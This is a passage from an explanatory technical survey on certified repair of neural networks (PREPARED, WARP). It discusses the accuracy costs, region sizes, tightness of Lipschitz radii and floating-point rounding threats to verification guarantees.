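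The six uncertified sentences may not have been faulty. DeepT is incomplete, so it can fail to certify a sentence whose answer never changes. If the true logit gap never falls below 0.3 but DeepT's lower bound is −0.1, the LP must still change the weights until the bound is positive. Tao and Thakur report no altered input that changed the answer on any of the six. The repair produced certificates that the original network lacked, but the experiment doesn't show that the repair corrected any errors.

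The choice of sentences also favors the method, since the ones DeepT couldn't process might have needed larger edits or had no repair. When $\varepsilon$ rose fivefold, the number DeepT could process fell from 66 to 26, which suggests that the verifier limited the size of the regions more than the LP did.

### The price in accuracy

The image experiments give a better idea of how large the drawbacks of a region guarantee are, because none of the 50 foggy photographs in each repair set had a certificate before repair. On CIFAR-10, Tao and Thakur compared PREPARED with APRNN, DL2, and SABR and STAPS, two training methods designed for certified robustness.

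| Method | Regions certified | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0 of 50 | 79.24% | – |
| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 78.96% | 20 s |
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.25% | 88 s |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 of 50 | 73.59% | 4,780 s |
| STAPS with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.38% | 15 s |
| SABR with verifier | 50 of 50 | 57.10% | 38 s |

APRNN lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy but left 45 regions uncertified. Some of PREPARED's larger loss probably comes from the requirement itself, because making a network robust around 50 misclassified photographs takes a larger change than correcting the photographs alone.

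The accuracy loss does not necessarily come from loose bounds. DL2, SABR and STAPS used a complete verifier, which never rejects a robust network if it has enough time, yet they lost more accuracy than PREPARED. These methods differ from PREPARED in how they search for weights, so the comparison is indirect. A direct test would compare each PREPARED edit with the smallest edit that works, but finding that edit is NP-hard in general.

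Robustness elsewhere also declined. The share of test images that the networks classified correctly and robustly fell from 75.8% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 20.5% to 16.8% on TinyImageNet.

Fine-tuning guarantees a region only if a verifier checks the result and the process finishes. On TinyImageNet, DL2 had certified 47 of the 50 regions when it reached the four-hour limit, while PREPARED certified all 50 in 11 minutes.

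### The size of the regions

The CIFAR-10 regions allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.5/255. Ordinary 8-bit images store brightness in steps of 1/255, so each region contains no other 8-bit image. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than one step, which might come from preprocessing. The TinyImageNet regions allowed changes of up to 1/255, enough for every pixel value to move one step up or down.

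For text, the natural comparison is the distance between words. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary is from its nearest neighbor, using the largest difference in any coordinate. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. Tao and Thakur's larger $\varepsilon$, 0.0005, is 1/60 of the smallest distance and about 1/200 of the median. Their smaller $\varepsilon$ is a fifth of the larger one. The two models may scale their word vectors differently, but with a factor of 60, the regions are very unlikely to contain a replacement word.

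*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) compares such distances with actual word edits. In a small classifier for toxic comments, a distance of 0.0001 was well below the average effect of dropping a letter. A distance of 0.001 reached the closest synonyms, and 0.005 overlapped the general range for synonyms. Thapliyal warns that these figures indicate only orders of magnitude. They come from a toy vocabulary, and replacing a word changes only one position, while the certified regions let every position vary.

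Regions this small can still matter if an attacker can alter the vectors directly. Zhang and colleagues name the relevant threats as gradient-based attacks and prompt tuning, which adjusts a model's input vectors by training. Someone who can only type text has to replace one token with another, and the certificates don't cover that.

Regions can be small because the correct answer leads by very little, as well as because the bounds are loose. When the lead is that narrow, a small change may actually reverse the answer, so even a perfect verifier could certify only a small region. Thapliyal blames narrow leads for the toxic-comment classifier's results. The share of correct answers that could be certified fell from 59% at a distance of 0.0001 to 13% at 0.002, and correctly detected toxic comments scored on average only 0.14 above the threshold.

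But Thapliyal's argument depends on the bounds being exact, and in general they aren't. The classifier applies the same linear step to each word in turn, and the method passes an interval through each step separately. As the earlier example with $(a+b,a-b)$ showed, this can widen the intervals even when every step is linear. Multiplying the matrices first would give the exact range, so some of the uncertified comments may be robust.

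Enlarging the regions can make them include sentences from the wrong class. *NLP Verification* (2024) found this in five of twelve experiments, where at least one region meant for one class of sentences also contained the vector of a sentence from another class. A repair that forced the same answer throughout such a region would guarantee a mistake on that sentence.

A better-shaped region may be more useful than a larger one. PREPARED could take its bounds from DeepT's zonotopes for synonyms, and might then repair a classifier against synonym attacks. But these bounds would be wider, so the LP might have no solution.

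### Certified radii after a WARP repair

WARP, which edits the dense layer before the final matrix of a text classifier, certifies a radius around each repaired example. For a logit gap $g$, the radius is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{g}{2L},\qquad L=\|W\|\,\|W_c\|,$$

where $W$ is the repaired matrix, $W_c$ is the final matrix and $\|\cdot\|$ is again a matrix's largest stretching factor. The activation function adds nothing to $L$, since neither ReLU nor tanh ever increases a distance.

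Hsu and colleagues tested how conservative these radii are by drawing 1,000 random changes from balls of increasing size and recording when the answer first changed.

| Task and model | Median certified radius | Median first change, in certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.211 | 25 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.016 | 400 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 0.305 | 25 |
| RTE, BERT | 0.028 | 250 |

No answer changed within its certified radius. But the multiples in the last column overstate how loose the bound is, because random changes rarely point in the most damaging direction. In 768 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.036 along any given direction, and the best of 1,000 such steps moves about 0.12. If the logit gap were linear, a random search would first change the answer at roughly eight or nine times the smallest distance that could change it.

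The formula is also slightly conservative, since the standard Lipschitz certificate, $g/(\sqrt2\,L)$, is 1.41 times as large. The published proof omits the $\sqrt2$, but dividing by 2 more than makes up for it. Together, these two effects could produce a multiple of about 12 even if $L$ were exact. The Lipschitz bound would then account for only a further factor of about two for DistilBERT, but 20 or more for BERT, so BERT's certificates do seem very loose.

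Hsu and colleagues attribute BERT's small radii to the larger weight changes its repair needed. The original weights must also be partly responsible, because on SST-2 BERT's dense layer had a norm of 13.4 before repair, compared with 1.5 for DistilBERT's.

These radii apply to the vector that enters the repaired layer, so they don't measure how much of the text may change. Hsu and colleagues measured the distance from each of 1,207 attack sentences to the nearest repaired example for DistilBERT on SST-2. The median was 37 certified radii, and only five sentences were within 20. The repaired model correctly classified 88% of the sentences between 20 and 25 radii away, but only 47% of those more than 50 away. The certificates don't cover sentences at these distances, so they explain almost none of the model's success on new attacks. The attack sentences were not rewordings of the repaired ones,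 so the distances don't show how far an attacker would have to move a repaired sentence.

A larger radius does not necessarily mean a better repair. On SST-2, removing the remain set raised DistilBERT's median radius from 0.211 to 1.057 but ruined its general accuracy.

### Tighter bounds for the same repair

PREPARED treats the bounds on its first edited layer as constants, so a better verifier can replace DeepT without changing the LP. In the overlapping-boxes example, reducing the overestimate from tenfold to twofold would make an impossible repair possible, though it would need a third more weight than with exact bounds.

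Verifiers have improved since Tao and Thakur's experiment, as Liu and colleagues' work on six-layer models shows. Zhang and colleagues certified 95 of 100 BERT-tiny answers at a distance of 0.002, four times the larger distance in the PREPARED experiment. But BERT-tiny is a far smaller network, and the certificates relied on an error term estimated from samples. WARP's certificates could improve too, since Hsu and colleagues note that their formula could use a tighter Lipschitz estimate.

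A verifier can also help after the repair. The new weights are then fixed, so a slower and more precise verifier may be able to certify a larger region than the LP required. It could also check whether part of the edit is enough. In the earlier PREPARED example with a poorly chosen slope, the LP raised a weight from 0.5 to 2 when 1 was sufficient. Moving the weight back towards 0.5 and verifying each value would find the smaller repair. No one has published an experiment that tries this on a transformer.

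### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

The proofs behind these guarantees usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) emphasize in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the order of operations matters too. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a network's scores can vary slightly.

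LP repairs are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because minimizing the change tends to put outputs at the limits the requirement sets. In the repair worked by hand earlier, the outputs ended at exactly 0.1 and −0.1, the two limits, so rounding could push either one just outside.

Requiring a margin solves the rounding problem for small computations. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about $6\times10^{-8}$. If a score is the sum of 768 products whose absolute values total 100, its error is at most about 0.005, far less than the gap of 1 that WARP requires. A finite list of inputs can also be checked directly by running the repaired network on the hardware that will use it.

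Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can make a verifier's claims false. They found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network, and they constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether conservative bounds leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors. The tests used Lipschitz certificates, the kind that WARP uses, for three image classifiers running in single precision. The certifier computed in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the normal radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

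The result changed when Murray tampered with the weights. Adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, and subtracting its effect in the next layer, leaves the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic. In single precision, the large numbers produce large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates at the normal radius were now false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of certificates were false. A repair that minimizes weight changes is unlikely to introduce such large biases, but it wouldn't remove them from a network that already had them.

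*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes calculating certificates with interval arithmetic that accounts for rounding. This protects the certifier's own calculation from rounding errors, but Szász and colleagues prove that a correct bound on the exact output may not contain the output the deployed network computes. They built networks with hidden behavior that appears only at a certain precision or order of additions, and every verifier they tested missed it.

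Murray's solution adds a proven limit on the network's rounding error to the certificate. It covers dense networks with activation functions that computers can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. In principle, it could cover the last two layers of DistilBERT, where WARP's certificates apply. It excludes tanh, which BERT uses in the same place, and does not cover attention.

A similar allowance for a whole transformer could be very large. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, prove a worst-case limit on rounding error that grows exponentially with the number of blocks. They identify the product of the query and key matrices as a major source of error. Layer normalization is another when an entry is close to the mean, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. In simulations with random weights, the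 median error was orders of magnitude smaller than the average, so large errors were rare, but a guarantee over a region would still have to allow for them.
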